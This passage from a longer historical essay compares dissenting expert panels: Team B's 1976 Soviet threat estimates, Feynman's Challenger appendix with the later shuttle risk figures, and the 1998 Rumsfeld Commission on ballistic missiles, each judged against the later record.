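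Pipes took up Wallop's argument in 1986, writing that his critics had asked why Team B reached its conclusions and whom they helped, but never whether they were true. Nobody, he wrote, accuses a doctor who diagnoses a fatal illness of wishing the patient harm. He also argued that the inquiry was unfair. Harold Ford, a recently retired CIA officer, had written the first draft, which accused Team B of conspiring with the Board, and the committee toned it down after Pipes, Nitze and Graham objected. Accused of exceeding his instructions, Pipes insisted that nobody had given him limits. The minutes partly support him, because they record that the Board had set no fixed mandate and that its representative, Robert Galvin, approved of criticising the way estimates were written.

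### Testing Team B against later evidence

Wallop and Pipes were right that accuracy matters, and people can now judge it better than the senators could. The most useful evidence comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Soviet Communist Party's leadership on the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. Podvig (2008) used them in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* to reconstruct the missile programmes that had alarmed Team B.

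Pavel Podvig, then a researcher at Stanford, found that the main decisions followed a bitter argument in Moscow at the end of the 1960s. Soviet leaders had to choose between keeping a vulnerable force that was useful only if it fired first and building one that could survive an attack and reply. They chose the second, so they hardened silos, designed guidance systems that would work after a nuclear strike, spent heavily on mobile missiles, and built early-warning radars and satellites.

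Team B had treated the hardening of command posts as clear proof of a plan to fight a nuclear war. Podvig reads similar work on missiles and command systems as preparation for retaliation. This work alone fits either account, because a country that hopes to win a war also wants its forces to survive. Accuracy is better evidence, because a country planning to destroy missiles in their silos needs accurate warheads. In the late 1970s Soviet engineers were developing a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy, but the leadership did not deploy it. The leadership also planned to level off at 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on land-based missiles by the early 1980s, while American analysts in 1981 and 1982 predicted about 10,000 by 1988. Interviews with senior Soviet officers after the Cold War also indicate that the Soviet Union did not seek a first-strike or war-fighting capability.

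Podvig attributes the Soviet programme mainly to the inertia of a military industry that nobody could restrain, but accepts that the Soviet Union wanted advantage, or at least parity. His documents count heavily against Team B's central military claim. Because they concern missiles, they can't show whether its sweeping claims about Soviet political ambitions were right.

Team B's narrower forecasts, such as the one for the Backfire bomber, are easier to check. The Backfire was a new Soviet aircraft, with just over twenty at two operational bases in 1976. The agencies were arguing over whether it could reach the United States. Team B replied that the argument did not matter because the bomber could be refuelled in the air. It forecast that perhaps 500 would be built by early 1984, which it thought was too many for targets in Europe and China alone. Later accounts usually put the number in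 service in 1984 at about 235. The Soviet Union had promised during the SALT II negotiations to build no more than thirty a year, which may explain part of the difference, but Team B had expected arms agreements to impose hardly any restraint.

Team B also misjudged the SS-16, a mobile missile whose development it expected to continue "apace". Soviet planners had meant to deploy about 260, but they found the missile unsatisfactory and agreed in SALT II to give it up.

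On anti-submarine warfare, the agencies had judged that the Soviet Union had little chance of being able to find and track American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B considered this far too confident. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines without using sound, and Team B found it hard to understand why no such system had appeared and suggested that one might already be in service, undetected. Like the Air Force's dissent on missile bases in 1961, this treated a lack of evidence as a reason for suspicion. Team B formally concluded only that the chance of success was not zero, a claim nobody could have ruled out in 1976. But no public evidence has since shown that the Soviet Union could find those submarines reliably, and the official forecast appears to have been right.

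Pipes continued to argue in this way after the exercise. In 1986 Stoertz suggested that Soviet behaviour since 1977 cast doubt on the belief that Moscow thought it could win a nuclear war. Pipes answered that Soviet writers had stopped boasting about victory largely because the publicity about Team B had shown them how much harm the boasts were doing. He thus treated Soviet talk of victory as proof of his theory, but did not accept silence as evidence against it.

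### The accuracy panel and the window of vulnerability

The panel on missile accuracy studied a question with a numerical answer, because engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads fall. Halving that radius improves the chance of destroying a hardened silo as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

On 9 September Roland Herbst told a joint meeting that his accuracy panel believed the estimates understated the quality of Soviet guidance instruments, but that there was no data on the quality of the guidance systems in the two most important new missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. Charles Lerch and Jim Drake of the air-defence panel doubted that American bombers could get through, and Drake thought Soviet defences could probably reduce an attacking force to 10 or 15 per cent of its original size. They also said that they had more data than they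 could evaluate in the time.

The agencies at first resisted the accuracy panel's conclusions, but later estimates moved towards them. Podvig's comparison with Soviet figures shows that this change made the estimates less accurate.

| Soviet missiles | American estimate before the exercise | American estimates afterwards | Soviet data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First with several independently aimed warheads, deployed from 1974 | about 470 m | about 400 m | 650–700 m |
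| Improved versions, deployed from 1979 | 280 m, expected in the early 1980s | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

The estimate that Herbst's panel thought understated Soviet missile accuracy already overstated it. Podvig considers the change from 470 to 400 metres minor in itself. The larger error followed in 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its missiles and American analysts apparently took them for the more advanced generation they had expected in the 1980s. Soviet engineers did reach an accuracy of 220 metres, but not on any missile in service before 1988. The Soviet figures may also overstate the missiles' accuracy, because the tests covered about 6,300 kilometres and the distance to American silos was 8,000 to 9,000.

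The mistake contributed to a public argument about a "window of vulnerability". Some analysts calculated that the Soviet Union would soon be able, in theory, to destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles with 210 of its own 1,400. American submarines and bombers could still have destroyed more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy. Those who warned of the window argued that a president left with weapons suited mainly to attacking cities would not dare use them, because the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return with the missiles it had held in reserve. They expected the danger to last from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived later in the decade, and thought Moscow could exploit it for political gains without firing anything.

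The argument also depended on the strength of Soviet silos. American estimates put it at 5,000 pounds per square inch and sometimes far higher. According to the Kataev papers, the strongest could withstand 1,500, and in 1979 about 40 per cent could withstand no more than 150. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union took until 1991 to reach, barely, the ability to destroy silos that American analysts had credited it with ten years earlier. By then, fear of a disarming Soviet attack had helped to justify a new land-based missile, the MX, and a more accurate submarine missile, the Trident II. In 1983 a presidential commission had dismissed the idea of such an attack.

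The senators had praised the technical panels because the two sides listened to each other and compromised. On accuracy, they compromised between two wrong figures, one further off than the other. Outsiders who were more polite and had a narrower question could still mislead, and the friendly tone may have made the result harder to doubt.

### Correction or capture

Team B's criticism of the estimates has held up rather well. The director's own staff confirmed that the estimators had attributed American ideas to Soviet planners and hidden comparisons inside their forecasts. Stoertz gave the panels some of the credit for later estimates that paid more attention to Soviet doctrine. To that extent, Team B made a useful correction that footnotes had not achieved.

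Team B's alternative picture was mostly wrong about the weapons, and it erred in the direction its members already leaned. They believed their case, unlike the assigned devil's advocates whom psychologists have since compared with real dissenters in experiments. Politics entered mainly through the question the panel was given. The Board thought the estimates were too low, had the outsiders look only for reasons why they might be, and helped to choose people who agreed. This fits fairly well with Rovner's category of indirect politicization, in which leaders signal what they would like to hear without demanding it, except that the panel's conclusions damaged a policy that Ford and Kissinger had themselves pursued. The pressure came from critics of that policy, some of whom sat on the administration's own advisory board.

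In his comparison with the missile gap, Moynihan assumed that the estimators' next mistake would resemble their last one. They had undercounted Soviet missiles in the 1960s, but in the mid-1970s they were overrating the missiles' accuracy, and a panel with instructions opposite to Team B's might have caught the error. Team B recommended that a new group of outsiders challenge the estimates every second year or so and report directly to the president, with no agency able to revise the text. The members would change each time, but the group would always "play the adversary role". The Senate committee instead proposed mixing opinions within each panel, and the 1998 commission on ballistic missiles, which people often compare with Team B, had members nominated by both parties. Neither Team B nor the committee proposed a second panel to argue that the threat was smaller.

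## Feynman's appendix to the Challenger report, 1986

Officials chose the members of Team B for their opinions. Richard Feynman, by contrast, was a physicist with no stake in the space programme when he joined the official Challenger inquiry ten years later. He fell out with its chairman over how to run it and published his own findings as an appendix to its report.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Six days later President Reagan set up a commission to investigate. His order gave it 120 days to establish the probable cause and recommend corrective action (Reagan Library, 1986). William Rogers, a former Secretary of State, was chairman, and the astronaut Neil Armstrong was his deputy. The thirteen commissioners and their staff interviewed more than 160 people and held 36 formal hearings (Physics Today, 1986).

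### Evidence from outside the hearings

Feynman taught at Caltech and had won a Nobel Prize. William Graham, the acting head of NASA and a former student of his, invited him to join the commission. In *An Outsider's Inside View of the Challenger Inquiry*, Feynman (1988) described how he asked NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to brief him the day before the commission first met. The second line of his notes recorded scorching on the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Hot gas had burned these seals on several flights.

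Feynman found the public hearings slow because officials were presenting a small fraction of what he had already learned from the laboratory. Armstrong said the commissioners would not do detailed investigative work. Rogers worried about leaks and wanted to proceed in "an orderly manner". He at first objected even to a private briefing at NASA headquarters, but gave way. At that briefing Feynman noticed a page of recommendations that listed the lack of a good secondary seal as "most critical" but, further down, included a conclusion from a computer model that it was safe to continue flying.

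A fellow commissioner, the Air Force general Donald Kutyna, then telephoned Feynman to ask what cold did to rubber. On 11 February, at a public hearing, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp, put it in iced water and showed that it did not spring back. The temperature at Challenger's launch had been 29°F, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. Kutyna explained many years later that Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission who still worked for NASA, had quietly given him test data on cold O-rings, and that he had steered Feynman to the subject to protect her. Feynman had noticed that Kutyna could get into trouble with the Air Force and that Ride had a job at NASA, whereas he himself belonged to no organisation that could put pressure on him.

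Feynman stayed on at the Kennedy Space Center after the other commissioners left and talked to technicians, who had noticed many problems but had no good way to report them. When a senator told Rogers that the commission needed investigators who would eat lunch with shuttle workers, Rogers replied that his Nobel prizewinner was doing just that.

At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters and engines, Feynman met Louis Ullian, a safety officer who had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosives to destroy it if it veered towards a city. Ullian had estimated the chance of failure at about 1 in 100, but senior officials told him it was 1 in 100,000. Feynman wondered whether the same gap existed elsewhere. He asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote roughly 1 in 200.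 The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, then said under questioning that his confidence was 100 per cent, minus 1 in 100,000.

### The tenth recommendation

Feynman sent a paper on these findings to Al Keel, the commission's executive officer, who promised to show it to everybody. Some weeks later Feynman discovered that neither the commissioners nor the staff had seen it. The commissioners liked much of it once they read it, but they were spending their meetings on punctuation and the colour of the report's cover. Feynman agreed to make the paper an appendix. Keel then crossed out whole sections, saying they repeated the main report.

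After the last meeting, Rogers proposed adding a tenth recommendation, that NASA should continue to receive the support of the government and the nation. Feynman objected that the commissioners had never discussed this and that the president had not asked for it. The recommendation also reminded him of the NASA page that listed serious problems and then recommended flying on. Rogers told him that the others had voted for it by telephone. Feynman called three of them, and two had never heard of it. David Acheson, a lawyer on the commission, told him that his objections would be appropriate for a National Academy of Sciences report, but that a presidential commission should say something for the president.

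Feynman sent Rogers a telegram asking to have his own signature removed unless the commission dropped the tenth recommendation and printed his appendix as the editor had left it. Rogers and Keel made Kutyna their go-between. Kutyna told Feynman that he was on his side, then relayed their arguments, one of which was that Rogers might withdraw the offer to print the appendix. This did not worry Feynman, because he could publish it himself. The commission printed the appendix and turned the recommendation into a closing thought that "urges" support for NASA. Keel asked for "strongly urges", and Feynman refused.

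Most of this account comes from Feynman, who told it as a comic story and quoted Rogers and Keel from memory. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* gives a harsher version, in which Rogers called Feynman "a real pain in the ass" and Feynman threatened to resign. Feynman wrote that he threatened only to withhold his name from the report. He also wrote that he liked Rogers, but that Rogers might have used his skill as a politician to bring that about.

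Under Smith's rule of 1950, the head of an intelligence agency could insist on a footnote. Feynman had no such right, so he threatened not to sign the commission's report unless it included his appendix. "Minority report" is a slightly misleading name for the appendix, because Feynman did not reject the commission's findings on the accident and he signed the main report. The appendix did go further than his colleagues had, and in plainer language.

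### Boosters, engines and software

Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Appendix F of the report, began with the disagreement between NASA's managers and engineers over the odds of losing a shuttle. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. In a 1985 study of missions that would carry plutonium, NASA officials wrote that because the shuttle had a crew, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also wrote that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgment rather than numerical probability. Feynman replied that, in that case, the managers' figure should not have differed so enormously from the engineers'.

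For the boosters, Feynman used Ullian's count of earlier solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable if the early flights of new designs were left out. With special care, engineers might do better than 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. A shuttle carried two boosters, so the risk of a booster failure on each flight was double these figures.

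Feynman then attacked the way officials treated past success as evidence of safety. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of its radius. Since a ring in a test had failed only when cut to a full radius, officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman argued that if a bridge beam cracked a third of the way through under its expected load, an engineer would conclude that the design had failed. The designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, and nobody understood why erosion varied from flight to flight, so it might be three times worse the next time. He wrote that a player of Russian roulette can take little comfort from surviving the first shot. The model that predicted erosion was a curve fitted to scattered measurements, some twice as high as the curve and some half as high.

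Feynman examined the main engines to find out whether the boosters were a special case. Engineers usually test materials, then parts, then the whole engine, but NASA had designed and assembled this engine all at once, which made faults expensive to find and fix. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known but unsolved problems.

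He also found that the standards had slipped. Under the original rule, NASA could certify an engine for a given time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failure. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the earliest point at which anyone had found a crack, and so lost the twofold safety margin. Inspectors had last seen uncracked blades at 1,100 seconds, so the cracks could have started well before the limit. Officials then argued that the original rule still held if only a completely broken blade counted as a failure.

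The engineers also disagreed among themselves about the engines. Those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, those at Marshall at 1 in 300 (about 1 in 200 in Feynman's later account), and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman's evidence for the managers' opinion was mainly NASA's study, Ullian's report and one manager's answer. The split between engineers and managers was less clear than later retellings suggest, but even the manufacturer's figure was ten times the managers'.

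Feynman thought the shuttle's flight software was excellent. Programmers checked each new line of code, then progressively larger sections. A separate group then took "an adversary attitude" and tested the result as a customer would. It had found errors only about six times, and the programmers traced each one to its origin. The group worked like a red team, but its tests gave clear results, which analysts judging Soviet intentions could not get. Managers had recently suggested cutting the tests because so few errors turned up, and Feynman advised against it. He was less impressed by the sensors that supplied data to the computers, since NASA had flown again with a type that kept failing.

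Feynman concluded that the chance of losing a shuttle was of the order of 1 per cent. Managers claimed a figure a thousand times lower, and he suggested that they did so either to secure funding or because they believed it and did not talk to their engineers.

### The odds against the record

The shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th. If the risk of loss is 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance that all 135 return is 0.99 to the power of 135, or about 26 per cent, which leaves a 74 per cent chance of at least one loss. The table shows the same calculation for the risk estimates from NASA's managers and from two formal assessments in the 1990s.

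| Estimate | Risk per flight | At least one loss in 135 flights | Two or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA managers, 1986 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |
| Engineers, 1986 | 1 in 100 | 74% | 39% |
| First 1990s assessment | 1 in 131 | 64% | 28% |
| 1998 assessment | 1 in 234 | 44% | 11% |

Two losses do not prove that the engineers' figure was right, but they practically rule out the managers'.

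*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the 1990s figures alongside a later NASA calculation, which used what engineers had learned from thirty years of flying to estimate the risk of the early flights. The later calculation put the risk at about 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 10 just before Challenger. So Feynman was right that the managers' estimate was too low, but his own was also too low, by a factor of about 10, while theirs was too low by a factor of about 10,000. As with the Soviet missile estimates of 1960, the best available answer lay outside the range that people were arguing about.

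The later calculation was made with hindsight and may overstate the risk. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) summarises a newspaper report that NASA put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. That implies between two and three losses by the time of Challenger. There had been one, though luck could easily account for the difference. John Shannon, then the shuttle programme manager, said there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. That may be true of the 1 in 10 figure, but Ullian had reached 1 in 100 from the record of earlier rockets, and Benjamin and colleagues also list an early analysis by Weatherwax that gave 1 in 35.

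### What NASA changed

NASA abandoned the managers' figure, but it is hard to credit Appendix F with the change. The main report had asked NASA to review its risk assessment and recommended an audit by the National Research Council. The GAO's *Space Shuttle*, a report by Congress's auditors, records that the council found NASA relied too much on qualitative judgment and urged it to calculate probabilities. The same audit would have followed if Feynman had signed the main report without adding an appendix.

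The new calculations were still too optimistic. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed assessment just before Challenger would have found only about a fifth of the real risk, and one in 1997 about a third. Analysts add up the ways known parts can fail and tend to miss unexpected interactions, such as foam from the fuel tank hitting the wing. Better calculations alone did not make the shuttle safer. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights and fell significantly only after the accidents had exposed its main causes.

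Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck the wing 82 seconds after launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed". The shuttle's designers had allowed for neither foam strikes nor eroded seals. After each safe landing, engineers and managers treated the damage as normal and took its recurrence as proof that the shuttle could tolerate it. In both cases, managers required worried engineers to prove that flying was unsafe.

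The Board nevertheless rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, saying it could be made only in hindsight, because a player knows that death may be imminent and NASA's staff did not think so. This fairly describes what the staff believed. But Feynman had written that officials "fooled themselves", and his comparison was about their reasoning, which was faulty whatever they believed. The night before Challenger flew, some of the booster manufacturer's engineers had also recommended against launching.

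Those engineers were overruled during a teleconference with NASA. Their managers asked for a private discussion, voted without them and withdrew the recommendation. When a NASA official then asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. NASA's regular reviews before each launch ended with signatures from everyone responsible, so senior managers could see who had signed but not what doubts they had. The Board found that this consensus in effect left "no one accountable".

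### Who answers for a personal view

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident agreed that a booster joint had failed. Its *The Cause of the Accident* concluded that "no other element of the Space Shuttle system contributed". The commission also criticised NASA's safety organisation and the pressure to launch. Feynman added a comparison with parts that had not failed, and evidence that managers and engineers held incompatible beliefs about risk. An agreed text would probably have softened his judgment that NASA exaggerated its product's reliability "to the point of fantasy". He signed the appendix alone, so he could publish that judgment without asking twelve other people to defend it.

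An agency's footnote may be worded by an analyst whom readers cannot identify, and Kent described representatives who argued for opinions they did not hold. Someone who writes a personal appendix, as Feynman did, has to justify it under their own name and cannot claim to be following instructions. Readers also know whom to question, which they don't when a panel reports unanimously, as the Rumsfeld Commission on ballistic missiles did in 1998. But no office has the job of pressing the point later, and Feynman died in February 1988, seven months before the shuttle flew again. An agency is still there when the next estimate is written the following year, and its head can be asked to defend or drop the point.

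Brigadier General Duane Deal, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, also signed a supplement, in the Board's *Report Volume II* (2003), that was "not written to refute" the main report. Deal feared that NASA, which had often ignored firm recommendations, would certainly ignore matters the Board had listed only as "observations", such as corrosion and weak quality inspection at Kennedy. He thanked Ride and three other members for helping with the text. According to CBS News' *Shuttle Board Member*, he told a reporter that he could not have looked at himself in the mirror if he had kept quiet about something that might cause the next accident. The Board published the supplement two months after the main report and noted that the first volume took precedence wherever the two conflicted.

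## The Rumsfeld Commission on ballistic missiles, 1998

In July 1998, the nine members of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, usually called the Rumsfeld Commission after its chairman, all signed a report that contradicted the intelligence agencies. They were outsiders who disagreed with one another about missile defence. They concluded that a hostile country could build a missile able to reach the United States much sooner than the agencies expected, and that the agencies might not notice. Feynman and Deal, by contrast, each wrote separately because their panels' agreed reports left out things they thought important.

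### The 1995 estimate

The agencies gave their opinion in NIE 95-19, written in November 1995 at the request of the Pentagon's missile defence office and Space Command. The CIA released a redacted text of the estimate, *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), in 2024. The analysts studied 18 countries, leaving out Russia, China, France and Britain, and judged that no other country would develop or acquire a ballistic missile that could threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states in the next 15 years.

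The missile programmes of North Korea, Iran and Iraq were based largely on the Scud, a short-range Soviet missile, and an ICBM needs a very different level of engine technology. Of the hostile countries, North Korea was the most advanced. Its Taepo Dong 2, still in development, might reach parts of Alaska and the far western Hawaiian islands, which the main judgment did not cover. The analysts thought that North Korea might have a longer-range missile as early as 2010, but only if its programme was both more aggressive than they believed and faster than they thought possible. They expected Iran to need at least 15 years, and Iraq at least as long even without sanctions and with substantial foreign help.

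The text contains several "alternative views" on details, but the released version does not name the agencies that held them. On the smaller Taepo Dong 1, one group thought North Korea could test it at any time and deploy it a year or two later. Another expected a first flight around 1997 and suspected that the missile might only be a way to try out new technology. One group gave 2000 as the earliest date for an operational Taepo Dong 2, and another gave 2005. Nobody in the released text disputes the 15-year judgment.

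That judgment soon became part of a political argument. Republicans in Congress were promoting the Defend America Act, which would have committed the government to a national missile defence as soon as possible. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, complained in *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat* that President Clinton and the bill's opponents were using the estimate to justify their position. Some members of Congress alleged that politics had shaped the estimate. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, made a narrower criticism in *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), finding that the agencies had worded their main judgment with "100 percent certainty", which the estimate's own caveats and gaps in evidence did not support.

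### The Gates panel

Congress also ordered an independent review. John Deutch, then the DCI, asked a predecessor, Robert Gates, to lead it. The six other members included the physicist Sidney Drell and Henry Rowen, a former chairman of the NIC. Their unanimous report, the CIA's *Missile Threats* (1996), found "no evidence of politicization", and they called it irresponsible to attack analysts' integrity just because one disagreed with them. They called the estimate "politically naive" and blamed senior managers, who had not warned the analysts how sensitive the subject was.

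Space Command had also asked about missiles that could hit allies and American forces abroad, but the analysts had left them out. The panel called the failure to consider Alaska and Hawaii more fully "foolish from every possible perspective". After months of delay, the analysts had rushed the final draft.

But the panel also found that the analysts had a stronger case than the one they published. China had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs, and India more than 15 to develop a satellite launcher, both with far greater resources than North Korea. A country that secretly bought all the parts would still have to make them work together and flight-test the missile. The analysts left out this reasoning, so readers had to take the conclusion on trust.

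The panel thought the analysts had paid too little attention to what the missiles were for, since a weapon meant to terrorise a city can be far cruder than one meant to hit a military base. The analysts had also been inconsistent. They dismissed ICBMs as too hard to build, whatever the motive, but dismissed cruise missiles fired from ships because they saw no motive, although such an attack was feasible. The panel recommended a permanent red team of inventive engineers to look for unexpected ways of threatening the United States before 2010. It still agreed that no Third World country was likely to develop and test its own ICBM by then.

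### Nine commissioners and one report

By the time the panel reported, Congress had created the commission in section 1321(g) of the defence authorisation act for 1997 (Public Law 104-201). Leaders of both parties in both houses nominated the nine members, and the DCI formally appointed them. Republicans, who controlled Congress, chose six.

The commissioners had very different opinions. Donald Rumsfeld had been Defense Secretary at the time of Team B, and Paul Wolfowitz had been one of its members. William Graham had invited Feynman to join the Challenger inquiry while at NASA, and James Woolsey had been Clinton's first DCI. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, had long criticised missile defence. General Lee Butler had commanded America's nuclear forces and now campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons. The others were Barry Blechman, an arms control specialist,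 William Schneider, a former State Department official, and General Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff.

The commissioners had six months and could see some of the government's most closely held intelligence. They wrote a 307-page secret report and published a summary on 15 July, the Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary* (1998). They explained that they had begun with different views about how to respond to missile threats and still had them, but were unanimous about the threat itself. Their main judgments were:

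- North Korea and Iran could each inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means.
- Iraq would need about ten years, counted in the fuller discussion from the end of United Nations controls.
- For several of those years, the United States might not know that the country had made the decision.
- If a country bought a complete missile, or fired a shorter-range one from a ship, there might be little or no warning.

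Unlike Team B, which had worked in secret with members who all leaned the same way, the commission had a mandate set by law, a published summary and members from both sides, as the Senate committee had recommended in 1978. Another difference was that the commission wrote its report after the agencies had finished theirs, so no rival team answered it point by point.

### What a country could do

The agencies had started from what they knew of a missile programme and worked forward. The commissioners asked what was known, what was not known, and whether a determined country could buy or steal what it lacked and hide its work until the missile was nearly ready. They looked at "inputs" such as foreign engineers, imported parts and the speed of construction, because these appear before test flights. They accepted that this meant going beyond what the evidence firmly supported, and wrote that the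 alternative was "a narrow focus on the certain that obscures the almost-certain".

According to the Rumsfeld Commission, assessments confined to known facts had lagged behind real programmes by two to eight years and had missed some entirely. The agencies had expected any country to test a missile repeatedly before deploying it, but North Korea deployed its medium-range No Dong after what seemed to be a single successful flight. The agencies had also called foreign assistance a "wild card", while the commissioners said it was a fact. Russia and China were helping Iran, and North Korea had supplied the missile that Pakistan tested in April 1998.

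Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a country will decide this year to build an ICBM, and an even chance that it would then succeed within five years. The country could have the missile in five years, but the chance that it will both decide this year and succeed in that time is only one in ten. The commissioners estimated how long a country would need after deciding to build a missile, and did not estimate how likely it was to make that decision.

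The commission's judgment of what countries could do was useful to planners. If a defence takes longer to build than the missile it is meant to stop, a government that waits for proof that another country has decided to build the missile will be too late. INR had made a similar argument about Soviet missiles in 1961. In the 1995 estimate, analysts judged that three friendly countries, India, Israel and Japan, could build an ICBM in as little as five years but probably would not choose to. The commission's headline covered only what countries could do, not what they were likely to do.

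The question also helps to explain the unanimity, because Garwin and Wolfowitz could agree on roughly how fast Iran could build an ICBM without agreeing on whether it would or what to do about it.

### The launch of 31 August 1998

The commissioners had written that Iran could test its medium-range Shahab-3 at any time, and it did so about a week after the report appeared. On 31 August North Korea launched a Taepo Dong 1 over Japan in an attempt to put a small satellite into orbit. The rocket had a third stage that nobody in American intelligence had known about. That stage failed, but the stages appeared to separate successfully.

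The U.S. Intelligence Community reviewed its own record a year later in *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), the public summary of a new NIE. In 1994 the agencies had expected both Taepo Dong missiles to fly years before the first one did. They had been about right on when North Korea would have a rocket with intercontinental range, but they had expected it to be the larger missile. In March 1998 they had also said they were highly confident that they could give five years' warning before a hostile country deployed an ICBM. After the launch they began to date the threat from the first successful flight test instead of from deployment.

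The launch is good evidence for the commissioners' claim that a programme could produce surprises, but weaker evidence that North Korea was close to threatening American cities. The agencies thought that a converted Taepo Dong 1 could carry only a light payload, probably too small for an early nuclear weapon, and North Korea had not shown that its warheads could survive re-entry. The unnamed analysts who suspected in 1995 that the missile was meant for testing technology turned out to be nearly right, since North Korea never flew it again.

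### How the 1999 estimate recorded doubt

The agencies wrote that they had taken the commission's recommendations into account. They now described what countries could do as well as what they were likely to do, and assessed threats to the whole United States, including Alaska and Hawaii. They acknowledged that counting from the first flight test made the threat appear a few years earlier. Some of the difference between the 1995 and 1999 forecasts therefore came from new definitions. The agencies projected that by 2015 the United States would most likely face ICBMs from North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq.

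One bracketed sentence near the beginning of the summary records that some analysts objected to the new approach. They believed that emphasizing what countries "could" develop gave too much credence to developments that might prove implausible. The summary does not name the analysts or their agencies, so a reader could not tell how widely the objection was shared.

The disagreement over dates is clearer. One group thought Iran's first test of an ICBM able to threaten the United States was likely before 2010 and very likely before 2015. A second put the chance at 50 per cent or less by 2010 but above 50 per cent by 2015. A third put it below 50 per cent even by 2015. The key points at the front mention only the first and third positions. Analysts also split over whether Iraq was likely to test such a missile by 2015.

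Cirincione, in *Prepared Statement*, told a Senate committee that the summary was careful but had potentially significant shortcomings. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* welcomed the summary's recognition that new missile powers did not need long test programmes.

### The forecasts against the record

| | 1995 estimate | Commission, 1998 | 1999 estimate | By December 2026 |
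|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Nothing able to reach the 48 states by 2010 | About 5 years from a decision | Most likely a threat by 2015 | First ICBM tests in July 2017 |
| Iran | At least 15 years | About 5 years from a decision | Probably a threat by 2015; analysts split | No ICBM |
| Iraq | At least 15 years, even with help | About 10 years after UN controls end | Possibly a threat by 2015; analysts split | No ICBM |

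The main judgment of 1995 was correct for the whole 15 years. North Korea suspended long-range tests in September 1999, during talks with the United States. It first flew the Taepo Dong 2 in July 2006, and the missile failed in less than a minute. The unnamed analysts who had expected no flight before 2000 were closer than those who had thought it might fly in 1996. A related rocket put a satellite into orbit in December 2012. North Korea tested a newer intercontinental missile twice in July 2017, and in November it tested a larger one that, by most calculations, could reach any part of the United States.

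The commissioners' forecast is harder to score because they did not date the decision to build a missile. If a country without a missile can always be said not to have decided yet, no outcome would count against the five-year forecast. But the commissioners also wrote that North Korea and Iran were each "even now pursuing" the ability to threaten American territory directly, so a reader in 1998 could fairly have expected missiles by about 2003. On that reading, the forecast was 14 years too early for North Korea and is more than 20 years too early so far for Iran. Its defenders can correctly point out that North Korea stopped testing for several years, but this shows how much the result depended on political choices, which the commissioners had set aside.

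Nobody could test the forecast for Iraq because United Nations controls were still in force when the United States invaded in 2003. Inspectors had just found Iraqi missiles that exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres but fell far short of the 5,500 kilometres that defines an ICBM.

American officials still make their estimates of an Iranian ICBM conditional on Iran deciding to build one, as the commission did. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Golden Dome Missile Threats* (2025), a chart published to support President Trump's planned missile shield, estimated that Iran could turn its space launchers into a militarily viable ICBM by 2035, "should Tehran decide to pursue the capability". That was about ten years away, twice the commission's figure, although the agency meant a usable weapon and the commission a first flight. According to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea could have 50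 long-range missiles by 2035* (2025), the chart listed 10 or fewer ICBMs for North Korea and none for Iran, but projected that Iran could have 60 by 2035. The Iranian projection depended on a decision that the agency did not say Iran had made. PISM, a Polish research institute, noted that no formal NIE had preceded the announcement of the shield.

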